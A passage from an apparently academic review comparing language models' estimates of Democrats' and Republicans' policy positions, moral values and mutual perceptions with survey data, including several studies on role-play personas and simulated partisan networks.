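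Here is a less extreme example with three options:

| | Oppose | Neutral | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Model | 10% | 20% | 70% |

To make the model's answers match the survey, we can move 10% of its respondents one step, from "support" to "neutral", and another 10% two steps, from "support" to "oppose". The distance is 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.3. In general, we add up the percentages from left to right in each row, take the difference between the two running totals at each option, and sum the differences. Here the running totals are 20, 50 and 100 for the survey and 10, 30 and 100 for the model. The differences are 10, 20 and 0 points, which sum to 30 points, or 0.3.

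A scale with more options allows larger distances, so researchers usually divide by the largest possible distance, which is the number of options minus one. Here that gives 0.3 / 2 = 0.15. Liu and colleagues subtract the result from 1, so a perfect match scores 1 and this model would score 0.85.

Unlike total variation, the Wasserstein distance accounts for how far apart the options are. If everyone in a party answers 4, a model that puts them all at 5 and one that puts them all at 1 both have a total variation of 1, but their Wasserstein distances are 1 and 3.

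The measure doesn't show the direction of an error, so a model that exaggerates the difference between the parties can get the same score as one that understates it. A model can also score well while knowing little about a group. Liu and colleagues asked an open model, OLMo 3.1 32B, to give a percentage for each answer option without naming any country, and compared the result with surveys from 66 countries and regions. Mongolia was the second-closest match, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers were spread almost evenly over the options, so a fairly even set of percentages matched them well. A model could get a high score for a divided party in the same way, so researchers should also report the score that an even split would get.

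### Voters or politicians

All of these measures assume that the model and the survey describe the same people. If the question is about "the Democratic Party", the model could answer about politicians while the survey answers come from voters.

A model can appear to stereotype a party's voters when it is describing the party's politicians. In the survey data that Jeoung and colleagues used, Democrats placed themselves at 3.46 on the seven-point scale from liberal to conservative, and Republicans placed themselves at 5.11. A model that puts the Democratic Party at 2, which the scale labels "liberal", has a γ of 0.88 for Democrats. That is a large exaggeration if the model was describing Democratic voters, but its answer may be accurate if it was describing Democrats in Congress.

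Comparing models' answers with people's guesses is fairer, because the survey also asked people about "the Democratic Party", but people and models may still interpret the phrase differently. It is better to specify which people the question is about, as Gong and colleagues did when they asked about the "populace living in the United States". A researcher could also ask separately about a party's voters and its members of Congress, and check each answer against data on that group. If a model gives the same answer for both, it probably isn't distinguishing between them.

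The word "typical" is similarly ambiguous. Using the answers of the most extreme liberals and conservatives as the true means lowers γ for conservatives from 0.42 to 0.08 on authority and from 1.70 to 0.88 on harm. A different reading of "typical" could therefore explain almost all of the apparent exaggeration about authority, but only about half of the exaggeration about harm.

### Wording and order

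A model's answer can also depend on details that have nothing to do with the party. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and two tests of prejudice. When they rephrased the items, most models were about as consistent as the 150 Americans who took both versions. But when they reversed the order of the answer options, many models changed their answers, and one small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, kept only 19% of its answers on a test of sexism.

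The models in that experiment were answering for themselves, but a model that favors whichever option comes first will probably also do so when it describes Republicans. The order especially matters for Jeoung and colleagues' results because high numbers always indicated the Republican side, so a preference for high or low numbers could look like a belief about a party. Asking each question in both directions and averaging the answers would remove much of this effect.

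When a model role-plays a person, its answers also vary with how that person is described. Shor and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, the same facts about 200 survey respondents in 100 different orders. The gap between the lowest and highest support for a policy was 6 to 20 percentage points, depending on the policy. It was largest for allowing abortion only in cases such as rape or incest, where support ranged from 21% to 41%. The standard deviation across the 100 runs was between 1 and 4 points, so a single run would usually have been close to the average, but a researcher who had done only one would not have known whether it was.

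Jung and colleagues also checked whether models' questionnaire scores predicted their behavior. They gave the models realistic moral dilemmas and rated how much their advice supported each moral foundation. The questionnaire scores were at best weakly related to those ratings. A model's questionnaire rating of Republicans may likewise poorly predict what it writes when a user asks about them, so researchers should score ordinary written replies as well.

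### The age of the survey

Jeoung and colleagues took their survey answers from a file that combines election studies from 1948 to 2020. Americans in the two parties have moved apart on policy since the 1990s, so an average over decades makes the gap look smaller than it is now. A model that described today's parties perfectly would therefore seem to exaggerate. Suppose Republicans and Democrats averaged 5.0 and 3.5 over the whole period, but 5.5 and 3.0 today. A model that gave today's figures would be correct but have a γ of 0.33 for each party. Using a recent survey and putting the year in the question would fix this.

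The results of a recent survey may also be in a model's training text if they were published before its developers finished collecting it. Gong and colleagues point out that the 2022 Cooperative Election Study appeared in March 2023, seven months before GPT-4o-mini's training data ended, though they think it unlikely that the data included results for their specific groups. Shor and colleagues chose a 2021 survey so that every model's training data would cover the period. Whether a model memorized the results doesn't matter if the goal is only to check that it describes Republicans correctly, but it does matter for predicting how the model will do on questions that no survey has covered.

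## Model estimates of partisan values against survey answers

Language models usually place Republicans to the right of Democrats, as surveys do, but they tend to place the two parties too far apart. The size of this error varies by subject. Models have exaggerated the parties' differences over policy, loyalty and authority, but they have mostly avoided people's worst mistake, underestimating how much conservatives care about those who suffer.

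### Policy positions

Jeoung and colleagues had six models from 2023 and 2024 place both parties on ten policy scales from the American National Election Studies, and compared the placements with voters' own positions. For Republicans, the models' average exaggeration factor (γ, where zero means no exaggeration) ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 8B to 1.66 for GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro. Survey respondents had also placed the parties, and their average factor was 0.44. The model results come from the plain question, without the extra instructions that the researchers tried as a remedy for exaggeration.

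The table shows the distance between the parties on each scale, first from voters' own positions and then as estimated by people and by two of the models. The abortion scale has four points and the others have seven.

| Topic | Real gap | People's guesses | Llama 2 70B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women's role in society | 0.27 | 0.79 | 3.00 | 2.60 |
| Urban unrest | 0.65 | 1.04 | 1.35 | 2.41 |
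| Rights of the accused | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.00 | 3.05 |
| Liberal to conservative | 1.65 | 2.24 | 2.00 | 3.58 |
| Jobs and living standards | 1.45 | 1.88 | 4.00 | 4.85 |
| Government services | 1.55 | 1.94 | 1.00 | 4.70 |
| Health insurance | 1.80 | 2.25 | 4.00 | 4.60 |
| Defense spending | 1.01 | 1.49 | 2.00 | 2.60 |
| Aid to Black Americans | 1.29 | 1.33 | 2.00 | 4.88 |
| Abortion | 0.50 | 1.47 | 2.00 | 0.85 |

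People overestimated the partisan gap on every item, by 42% in total. Llama 2's estimate of the total gap was double the actual figure, and GPT-3.5's was more than triple. On health insurance, GPT-3.5 placed Republicans at 6.9, almost at the private insurance end of the scale, but their actual average was 4.9.

There were exceptions. Llama 2 gave both parties a 4 on the rights of people accused of crimes and understated the gap on government services. On abortion, GPT-3.5 estimated the gap more accurately than people did.

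The figure of 0.44 makes people look less accurate than they were. Most of it comes from the item on women's role, where the real gap is so small that people's γ reached 3.26. Without that item, their average is 0.13. Dividing the total error about Republicans by the total gap avoids this problem. By this measure, people (0.16) did considerably better than Llama 2 (0.49), GPT-4 (0.78), Gemini Pro (1.22) and GPT-3.5 (1.36).

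These factors all describe errors about Republicans, but GPT-4 made larger errors about Democrats. On aid to Black Americans, it put Republicans at 5.1, almost exactly their average of 5.09, which gives a γ of zero. It put Democrats at 2.0, but their average was 3.8. When Jeoung and colleagues reran GPT-4 with different amounts of randomness, it placed Democrats about 1.4 to 1.5 points too far left on average, and Republicans about half a point too far right.

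### Moral values

Jeoung and colleagues also had the models answer the Moral Foundations Questionnaire for each party and compared the results with answers from 266 Republicans and 450 Democrats. The average γ for Republicans ranged from −0.33 for Llama 3 8B to 0.90 for Qwen2.5 72B, and for five of the six models it was lower than on the policy items. Within these averages, γ differed widely between foundations, as the figures for four of the models show.

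| Model | Harm | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | −0.55 | 0.18 | 0.86 | −0.13 | −0.27 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.06 | 1.13 | 0.22 | 0.09 | −0.16 |
| GPT-4 | −0.44 | −0.49 | 2.14 | 1.25 | 0.48 |
| Gemini Pro | −0.04 | 1.13 | 1.05 | 0.49 | −0.40 |

A positive number means that the model placed Republicans further from Democrats than Republicans' own survey answers did. For harm and fairness, this means the model rated Republicans as less concerned than they say they are, and for the other three, as more concerned.

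All four models' estimates of Republicans' concern for harm were close to Republicans' own answers or slightly too high. Graham and colleagues' participants were much less accurate about conservatives, with a γ of 1.70 on the items about the relevance of harm and 0.47 on the items that ask for agreement. Three of the four models overstated Democrats' concern for harm, which made their estimated gap between the parties too wide. All four overstated how much Republicans care about loyalty.

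Role-play gives a similar result. In *Investigating Political and Demographic Associations in Large Language Models*, Smith-Vaniz, Lyon and colleagues (2025) asked four models (GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek's chat model and an open model called Wizard-Vicuna) how strongly they agreed with moral statements. The prompt either mentioned no identity, told the model to answer from the perspective of someone with a liberal or conservative ideology, or supplied a persona, which was a short biography built from traits that Pew Research Center surveys link to one side. One conservative persona was a 61-year-old Protestant who owned a struggling hardware store in Iowa. The liberal personas included a startup founder in Singapore and an artist in Vancouver, which is odd for a comparison with American liberals.

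The human answers came from Graham, Haidt and Nosek's 2009 study. Role-played conservatives differed from human conservatives on every foundation, by about 0.5 to 0.8 standard deviations.

The signs in the published results are inconsistent, so they don't show directly whether the models scored too high or too low. But Smith-Vaniz and colleagues write that the models' default answers were higher than people's on every foundation. Given that, the sizes of the other differences are consistent only with role-played conservatives scoring higher than human conservatives on all five foundations, including harm and fairness.

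The high scores may reflect a tendency to agree with statements rather than a belief that conservatives are unusually moral. Agreeing with a statement generally counts toward one of the foundations, so a model that tends to agree would score high on all of them. This tendency would also explain why the default answers closely resembled the role-played conservatives' answers on everything except fairness, a resemblance that might otherwise look like a conservative bias. Another possible cause is a mistake in converting between scales, since the prompt describes a scale from 0 to 5 while the paper describes scoring from 1 to 6. Such a mistake would shift every score by a point.

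Comparing each model's conservatives with its own liberals removes most of this problem, because a general tendency to agree or a shifted scale should affect both groups. The next table shows these gaps, calculated from the published differences. A positive number means conservatives scored higher than liberals.

| Foundation | Humans | Simple role-play | Personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | −0.55 | 0.03 | −0.28 |
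| Fairness | −0.67 | −0.14 | −0.32 |
| Loyalty | 0.29 | 0.89 | 1.58 |
| Authority | 0.82 | 1.55 | 2.74 |
| Purity | 1.04 | 1.50 | 2.57 |

In simple role-play, the models made the gap between liberals and conservatives three times as large as in the survey answers on loyalty and nearly twice as large on authority, and they erased it on harm. The simulated conservatives put far more weight than the simulated liberals on loyalty, authority and purity. The personas exaggerated these three differences even more, and they also understated the differences on harm and fairness.

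The conservative personas differed most from human conservatives on purity (d = 2.30) and authority (d = 2.64), scoring too high on both. Each difference is about 1.4 points on a scale whose ends are five points apart. The d values are so large partly because the answers in these two comparisons varied little. With the variation found in the simple role-play comparison, the same differences would give a d of about 1.4 for purity and 1.5 for authority, which are still large effects.

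Jeoung's and Smith-Vaniz's teams used different models, prompts and human samples, but both found that models exaggerate how much conservatives value loyalty and do not portray them as indifferent to harm. Their results differ on purity, because three of the four models in Jeoung and colleagues' table slightly understated Republicans' concern for it. The role-play experiment also has a weak human benchmark, which comes from the same old, unrepresentative website sample as Graham and colleagues' self-reports.

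### Comparing models with people

People's guesses about policy were more accurate than the models' in Jeoung and colleagues' data, but another experiment found the reverse for one of the two parties. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) tested whether talking to chatbots that speak for a typical Republican or Democrat changes people's views. They first gave GPT-4o, in each role, six statements about buying environmentally friendly products and used its token probabilities to calculate an average answer from 1 to 5. They also asked 248 Democrats and 252 Republicans for their own answers and for their guesses about the other party.

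| Party described | Members' own answers | Bot's answers | Other party's guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 3.73 | 3.08 | 2.16 |
| Democrats | 4.15 | 4.58 | 3.96 |

Both bots were more extreme than the people they represented, but the Republican bot was off by 0.64 points, while Democrats' guesses about Republicans were off by 1.57. Democrats thought the average Republican opposed green products. The bot was close to neutral, and real Republicans were moderately in favor.

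The Democratic bot, however, was off by 0.43 points, more than twice the 0.19-point error in Republicans' guesses about Democrats. The bot overestimated how green Democrats are, while Republicans slightly underestimated it.

The exaggeration factors don't show that GPT-4o had a better picture of Republicans than the older models did. The real gap between the parties was only 0.42 points, so γ is about 1.5 for the Republican bot and 1.0 for the Democratic one, both within the range that Jeoung and colleagues found on policy. The difference is on the human side of the comparison, where Democrats' guesses about Republicans give a γ of 3.7.

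One reason may be whose guesses the researchers averaged. Jeoung and colleagues kept survey respondents from both parties, so their human average seems to combine what Republicans and Democrats said about Republicans. Lira Luttges and colleagues looked only at guesses about the other side. This choice can matter a great deal. In Graham and colleagues' study, for example, conservatives accurately estimated the gap between the two camps on the relevance of harm while liberals got it wrong, and an average over all participants would hide that difference.

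The items differ too. Politicians campaign on health insurance and defense, so people have often heard where the parties stand. They hear much less about whether Republicans like to buy green products, and may rely on a general impression that Republicans don't care about the environment. The surveys also asked about "the Republican Party", while the newer experiment asked about a typical Republican.

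People probably also had an advantage because the survey data span several decades. Each respondent guessed about the parties of the time, while the models probably described today's parties, which are further apart than the parties were on average over that period.

Jeoung and colleagues' data include no human guesses about moral values to compare with the models' guesses. Graham and colleagues' participants had an average γ of 1.14 for conservatives, higher than that of any of the six models. The samples and wording differed, so this is weak evidence, but it gives no reason to think that people would have outperformed the models on values as they did on policy.

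A Democrat who asks a chatbot about Republicans may therefore get an answer that is exaggerated but still more accurate than what she already believed. A Republican who asks about Democrats has less to gain and could end up further from the truth. The evidence for this difference comes from one model, one topic, and people who take online surveys.

### Newer models and errors about Republicans

The draft by Shor and colleagues compares the most models, about 30, including GPT-5 mini, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash, which came out in the second half of 2025. The researchers took 30 policy questions from a 2021 survey of more than 17,000 Americans and compared the share of each party that supported a policy in the models' role-play with the share that supported it in the survey. The table gives the median error over the 30 questions, in percentage points.

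| Model | Whole public | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 8.9 | 10.4 | 11.2 | 29.2 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 8.4 | 12.4 | 15.7 | 23.5 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 10.4 | 8.4 | 14.7 | 24.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 9.7 | 10.9 | 20.7 | 19.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 6.5 | 11.7 | 11.2 | 30.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.7 | 20.0 | 13.6 | 33.3 |

Every model in the draft, including the ones not shown here, was less accurate about Republicans than about Democrats. Even GPT-5 mini, which had the smallest error about Republicans, was off by 19 points.

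Gemini 3 Flash was one of the most accurate models for the public as a whole and one of the least accurate for the parties. This can happen when a model overestimates both how conservative Republicans are and how liberal Democrats are, because the two errors can cancel out in the estimate for the whole public. A model that predicts national polls well may therefore still be inaccurate about each party.

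The newer models were not clearly more accurate. The error, weighted by group size, was 16.0 points for GPT-5 mini and 15.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is more than two years older. Gemini 3 Flash had an error of 21.7 points, compared with 16.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. But these are small, cheap versions, and their makers' strongest models might do better. The models may also have placed the parties further apart in role-play than they would have if asked for percentages.

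It isn't clear why the errors about Republicans are larger. Gong and colleagues also found that GPT-4o mini was less accurate about conservatives, even when it stated percentages. On Jeoung and colleagues' policy items, however, GPT-4 was less accurate about Democrats. The choice of questions could partly explain the larger errors about Republicans. Several of the policies in the 2021 survey, such as background checks for gun buyers, are popular in both parties. A model that predicts Republicans will oppose whatever Democrats support would be wrong only about Republicans on these policies.

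A model's errors can also favor one side. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) uses models' answers recorded almost every day of the 2024 American presidential campaign. Each model had to predict what percentage of voters would rate a candidate favorably or unfavorably in exit polls. The paper compares these predictions with five polls from that summer and fall.

All nine models that gave usable answers about Kamala Harris overestimated her popularity. Their median prediction was that about 60% of voters would view her favorably, roughly 10 to 15 points above the polls. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o predicted more than 80%. Predictions for Donald Trump were off by about 5 to 10 points, and were too high or too low depending on the model and the poll. Letting the models search the internet did not consistently make them more accurate. Some models refused to predict, and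 Claude 3 Haiku refused for Harris but not for Trump, so the nine may not be typical.

The question was about voters in general, so the results don't show how the models would have estimated the views of Republicans or Democrats separately. A model could overestimate Harris's popularity by overestimating her popularity among Democrats, her popularity among Republicans, or the number of Democrats. Simply exaggerating both parties' views would not produce this result, because the overestimates of Democrats' support and Republicans' hostility would largely cancel out.

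### Variation within a party

Even a model that gets both parties' averages right can misrepresent them by making each party's members too alike. On health insurance, Republicans' average in the election studies was 1.8 points higher than Democrats', but the standard deviation within each party was about 1.9, which gives a d of about 0.95. If you picked one Republican and one Democrat at random, the Republican would be more in favor of private insurance only about three times in four. GPT-3.5 placed Republicans at 6.9 and Democrats at 2.3, which suggests that the two parties' views hardly overlap.

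The model was asked for a single position for each party, so those placements are not evidence that it believes the parties are uniform. Role-play is a better test because the model has to answer as individual people. In Gong and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o mini's role-play answers varied far less than real people's.

To find the cause, Shor and colleagues ran the same regressions on the real respondents' answers and the models' answers, with party, ideology and demographic characteristics as predictors. On every issue, the models' answers depended much more on party than the respondents' did, and the researchers found much less evidence that the models used the other characteristics accurately. The models will therefore give much the same opinions to two Republicans who differ in age, religion and income. The draft also cites Bisbee and colleagues, who had earlier found that models overestimate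 both ideological polarization and partisans' certainty.

If models rely mostly on party, they should estimate the views of people who are unusual for their party poorly. Shor and colleagues conclude that they do, and give Black Republicans as an example. Their figures for GPT-3.5 Turbo are less clear. Its median error was no higher for the 121 Black Republicans in the survey (27 points) than for white Republicans (29 points). But it seems to have identified the majority view among Black Republicans on only half of the questions, compared with 83% for white Republicans. Among Democrats, the error was larger for Black respondents, as expected, at about 16 points compared with 9 for white respondents.

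The percentages that GPT-4o mini stated had nearly the right spread, so a model may have information about how partisans vary even when its role-played partisans are uniform. Asking a chatbot what share of Republicans support a policy may therefore give a much better sense of their disagreements than asking it to speak as a Republican.

### Countries with more than two parties

Exaggeration is harder to define where there are several parties, because γ compares a party with one other group. If voters for a left-wing, a middle and a right-wing party average 2, 4 and 6 on a seven-point scale, and a model puts the middle party at 5, the model has exaggerated that party's difference from the left-wing party (γ = 0.5) and understated its difference from the right-wing party (γ = −0.5). Researchers would have to report the error for each pair of parties, or give it in scale points instead.

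The evidence from outside the United States is mostly of a different kind. Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, tested how predictable different parties' language is to a model. They used perplexity, which summarizes how low a probability the model gave to each token:

perplexity = 2^(−(1/L) × log₂ P)

Here P is the probability the model gives to the whole text, and L is the number of tokens in it. If the model gave every token a probability of one quarter, the perplexity would be 4. A higher perplexity means the text was harder to predict.

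Lerner and Yvon ran ten models on party manifestos, speeches in national parliaments and debates in the European Parliament, in 37 languages. For most languages, how predictable a text was depended significantly on which party it came from. For ten of the languages, they also sorted the parties with manifestos into five families and ranked the families from 0 (least predictable) to 4 (most predictable). Each family would average 2 if a model predicted them all equally well. Social democratic parties averaged between 3.0 and 3.3, depending on the model, and nationalist and radical right parties between 0.4 and 0.8.

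Conservative parties averaged between 2.4 and 3.1, higher than the parties to the left of the social democrats, at 1.5 to 2.2, so this is not a simple preference for the left. Results were also uneven within Portugal. The largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, needed an average of 117 bits to encode a passage from the Socialist Party's manifestos and 141 for one from Chega, a far-right party, after the researchers had matched the passages for length. (Each halving of a text's probability adds one bit.) But in parliamentary speeches, Livre, a left-wing party, had the highest figure.

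Perplexity measures how familiar a model is with the way a party's politicians write and speak, not how well it knows what the party's voters value. A party's texts could be hard to predict because they use unusual words or cover unusual subjects. A model could also predict Chega's speeches poorly but still estimate its voters' views accurately, for example from newspaper reports of surveys. The results do suggest checking for errors in estimates for nationalist parties' voters, because if models have learned less from those parties' own texts, their estimates may depend more on what other people have written about them.

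## Whether models reproduce partisans' beliefs about each other

A model can describe Republicans accurately and still have no idea what Democrats think of them. Braley, Lenz and Adjodah (2023), in *Why voters who value democracy participate in democratic backsliding*, argue that people vote away democracy partly because they believe their opponents will undermine it. A model that knew how Democrats and Republicans had answered their questions about seven undemocratic actions would reply as follows:

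| Question | Accurate answer |
|---|---|
| How many of these actions would the average Republican take? | 1.2 |
| You are a Republican. How many would you take? | 1.2 |
| You are a Democrat. How many would the average Republican take? | 5.0 |

A model that always answers 1.2 describes Republicans accurately but not Democrats' beliefs about them, while one that always answers 5.0 reports Democrats' misperception as a fact about Republicans.

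### Answering as a member or as an outsider

Kang and colleagues wanted simulated partisans to answer as members of a party do, not as outsiders imagine they do. A model with the outsider's view might play a Republican who is happy to close polling stations in Democratic towns, because Democrats expect this of Republicans. Something similar happens with other groups. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared models' role-play answers with texts by group members and with outsiders' imitations of those members. Many of the answers, including those given as a woman or a member of Generation Z, were closer to the imitations.

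Kang and colleagues replaced the usual short description of a person with a long life story, which they generated by having base models play someone being interviewed for an oral history. The ten questions started with the person's whole life and went on to subjects such as their neighborhood, health and political views. The model received its earlier answers along with each new question, so each answer could build on the ones before it. A chat model then checked each answer and rejected any that contradicted the story or contained stray material such as computer code.

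The researchers produced about 40,000 stories this way, and those that covered all ten questions averaged about 2,100 words. They estimated each narrator's party, age, race and other characteristics, and matched the stories to people who had taken real surveys. Then they gave a base model each story, followed by the survey questions.

They tried to reproduce three surveys of Americans:

| Survey | Democrats | Republicans | Questions | Gap to reproduce |
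|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, 2022 | 1,886 | 1,551 | How moral, honest, intelligent, hard-working and open-minded each party's members are | Between how a party's members and its opponents rate it |
| Braley and colleagues, 2021 | 813 | 723 | Support for six undemocratic actions | Between what opponents expect of a party's members and what the members say |
| Moore-Berg and colleagues, 2018 | 533 | 520 | Warmth toward each party | Between the ratings people expect from the other party and its real ratings |

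The next table shows the results for Mistral-Small, an open model with 24 billion parameters. The simple prompt listed questions and answers that gave the person's party, age, income and so on. The figures are Wasserstein distances between the simulated and human answers, so lower is better.

| Survey | Democrats, simple prompt | Democrats, life story | Republicans, simple prompt | Republicans, life story |
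|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traits | 0.174 | 0.080 | 0.215 | 0.136 |
| Undemocratic actions | 0.205 | 0.119 | 0.167 | 0.140 |
| Warmth | 0.144 | 0.078 | 0.176 | 0.106 |

Kang and colleagues tested five base models on each of the three surveys, for 15 combinations. The long life stories gave the closest match of any prompt for Democrats in all 15 combinations, but for Republicans in only 10. In the other five, an earlier method with shorter life stories did better.

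Both the length and the consistency of the stories seem to matter. Using more interview questions improved the match with the warmth survey. Rejecting inconsistent answers cut the distance by 41% for Democrats and 54% for Republicans.

Even so, the simulated partisans were less hostile than real ones. On five-point scales in Pew's survey, Democrats rated Democrats 1.63 points better than Republicans did. Mistral-Small reproduced 1.02 points of this gap with life stories and only 0.05 with the simple prompt. With life stories, the five models reproduced between 43% and 82% of the gaps in how people rated the two parties.

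The figure of 0.05 counts against the explanation that simple prompts produce an outsider's view. An outsider's caricature should exaggerate partisans' disagreement about the Democratic Party, but these simulated partisans hardly disagreed at all. The simple prompts probably barely made the model answer as a partisan. The experiment is good evidence that life stories help, but weaker evidence that they help by replacing an outsider's view with a member's.

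### Partisans who are too alike

Kang and colleagues compared their method with Generative Agent, which uses the chat model GPT-4o. In Generative Agent, models acting as experts, such as a psychologist and a political scientist, write notes on a person's life story, and GPT-4o reasons from the notes to predict how that person would answer.

GPT-4o's simulated partisans exaggerated partisan bias by more than 50%, as measured by Cohen's d. On Pew's questions about Democrats, d was 3.63 for simulated partisans and 2.21 for real ones. But the gap in average answers was smaller for simulated partisans, at 1.26 points compared with 1.63. Dividing each gap by its d gives a standard deviation of about 0.35 for GPT-4o's answers and 0.74 for people's. GPT-4o's partisans were a little less hostile than real ones on average, but far too similar to each other. They rarely chose extreme answers such as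 "a lot more immoral".

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the life stories, because they were given to base models while the rival method used a chat model. The type of model probably matters. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, compared the base and chat versions of seven models on ordinary conversations. They conclude that base models predict what people say next more accurately and retain more of the variety in how people talk. Chat models can also refuse to answer in character, as DeepSeek-R1 did on ethical grounds when Kang's team asked it how a simulated partisan would answer a question about closing polling stations.

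Meta-perceptions, or how partisans expect the other side to judge them, were the hardest to reproduce. Real partisans expect harsher judgment than they get. With simple prompts, the partisans simulated by Llama 3.1 70B instead expected to be judged too kindly, as did GPT-4o's Democrats. A researcher who relied on them would conclude that partisans are too optimistic about how the other side judges them. Qwen2.5 72B got the direction right with the simple list, but its gap between expected and actual judgment for Republicans was almost four times the human one. With life stories, all five models got the direction right, though Qwen2 72B more than doubled the gap for Republicans.

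### How beliefs change after a briefing

A model could match what partisans believe today and still be wrong about what would change their minds. In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) tested this with data from America in One Room, a 2019 event where 526 registered voters took a survey, received balanced briefings, discussed five areas of policy, and took the survey again. Wali and Tayyab gave models each participant's party and 12 other characteristics, and asked the survey questions with and without the briefings.

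Five of the questions were about "those people", meaning supporters of the other party. Participants rated their agreement with statements such as "They are not thinking clearly" from 0 to 10. Their average score fell by 0.21 after the event, which Wali and Tayyab interpret as a decline in hostility. GPT-5.1's score rose by 0.50, and DeepSeek V3's barely changed. The scores fell by 1.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 1.04 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.42 for Llama 3.3 70B. Wali and Tayyab conclude that these three models exaggerate the human change by a factor of five to seven.

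Most of that exaggeration, at least for Gemini, comes from the scoring. One of the five statements is favorable: it says the other side has good reasons for its views. Participants agreed with it much more after the event (+1.01), but this was scored as an increase in hostility in the published average, which cancels about half of the decline on the other statements. The table uses the published averages for each statement, with the favorable one reverse-scored.

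| | Hostility before | Hostility after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 6.43 | 5.82 | −0.62 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4.87 | 5.40 | +0.53 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.19 | 4.88 | −1.31 |

With this correction, Gemini overstates the change by a factor of about two, rather than six or seven. GPT-5.1 still moves in the wrong direction, and is further from the participants than in the published figures. Its simulated partisans nevertheless ended up less hostile than the real ones, because they started out much less hostile.

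Wali and Tayyab acknowledge that the participants may have softened because, besides reading briefings, they met supporters of the other party in moderated groups and heard from competing experts. When the researchers added a simulated group discussion, GPT-5.1's increase shrank from 0.50 to 0.17 but did not become a decrease.

A control test replaced the briefings with encyclopedia articles on subjects such as pasta and chess. The hostility scores of GPT-5.1 and Gemini both fell by 0.75. These articles give no reason to think better of Republicans, so part of any change must come from putting a long text in the prompt. Relative to the irrelevant articles, the political briefings raised GPT-5.1's score by 1.25 and lowered Gemini's by 0.61. GPT-5.1's increase therefore seems to be a reaction to political content.

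The phrase "those people" causes another difficulty, because 200 of the 526 participants were independents and had no obvious opposing party. Wali and Tayyab reran the questions for the other 326 with the parties named:

| | Change in score for the other party | Change in score for own party |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | +0.24 | −1.09 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −0.34 | +0.42 |

GPT-5.1's partisans still became more hostile to the other party, though by half as much. Gemini's partisans answered much like the participants about the other party. Wali and Tayyab say Gemini's error was in its partisans' answers about their own party, and they call it favoritism. That label is doubtful because four of the five statements are criticisms, so a higher score more likely means that Gemini's partisans became harsher about their own party. By the same logic, GPT-5.1's partisans became kinder to theirs. Wali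 and Tayyab also give no human answers about people's own party, so it isn't clear how the models' answers should have changed.

The models were run in December 2025 and January 2026, with GPT-5.1's reasoning turned off. Newer models, or GPT-5.1 with reasoning turned on, could respond differently.

### Simulated friends and followers

Researchers also use models to simulate communities, in which beliefs about the other party affect who talks to whom. In *Validating LLM-generated political networks with survey-reported partisan exposure*, Tonin, Tizzoni and colleagues (2026) built 100 personas from respondents to an American election survey and had five open models choose each persona's friends from the others. The respondents had rated how many of their friends and family were Democrats and how many were Republicans, from 1 (none) to 5 (all).

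Larger models were no more realistic than smaller ones about partisans' friendships. Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B overstated how many friends Democrats and Republicans have in their own party and understated how many they have in the other. Llama 3.1 70B's errors exceeded one point on the five-point scale. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B instead understated how many Republican friends nearly everyone has, including Republicans.

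Part of the excess separation may arise because the survey question included relatives, whom people don't choose, while the models chose only friends. This would not explain why the smaller models gave Republicans too few Republican friends.

These errors are easy to miss in a network that looks realistic overall. Of the 1,000 networks that Tonin and colleagues generated, 332 resembled real friendship networks on all five structural measures, such as how many friends people have and how tightly they cluster. But even among these, the same persona could have quite different friends in two networks with almost the same overall degree of political sorting. For Qwen2.5 7B, they often differed by about one point on the survey's scale.

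The wording of a persona can also produce the polarization that a simulation is supposed to study. In *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026) put 500 simulated users on a platform resembling Twitter, mostly using GPT-4o mini. They based the personas on respondents to the 2020 American National Election Studies. They wrote each persona to describe the respondent as hating anything they had rated 10 or below on the feeling thermometer and loving anything they had rated 90 or above.

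Before the simulated users interacted, the gap between their warmth toward their own party and toward the other was 15 points wider than the gap among the survey respondents. Deleting the love and hate statements reduced the gap to the survey's level. But the simulated Democrats still described Republicans as hypocritical, selfish and mean, and the simulated Republicans said the same of Democrats. Those judgments softened only when the researchers also deleted the sentence naming the user's party.

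On the platform, users with the full persona followed almost nobody from the other party. When the researchers removed the love and hate statements, the party and the past vote from the persona, the share of follows that crossed party lines approached the 21.5% that another team had measured among American legislators on Twitter. Michailidis and colleagues note that legislators are not typical users. No version of the persona matched all of their benchmarks.

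The platform was the same throughout, so the segregation came from the personas. Michailidis and colleagues suggest that a survey answer becomes too prominent when it turns into an instruction. A respondent who rates the other party at 5 may rarely think about it, but a model told "You hate Republicans" receives that statement before every decision.

### When a misperception is the right answer

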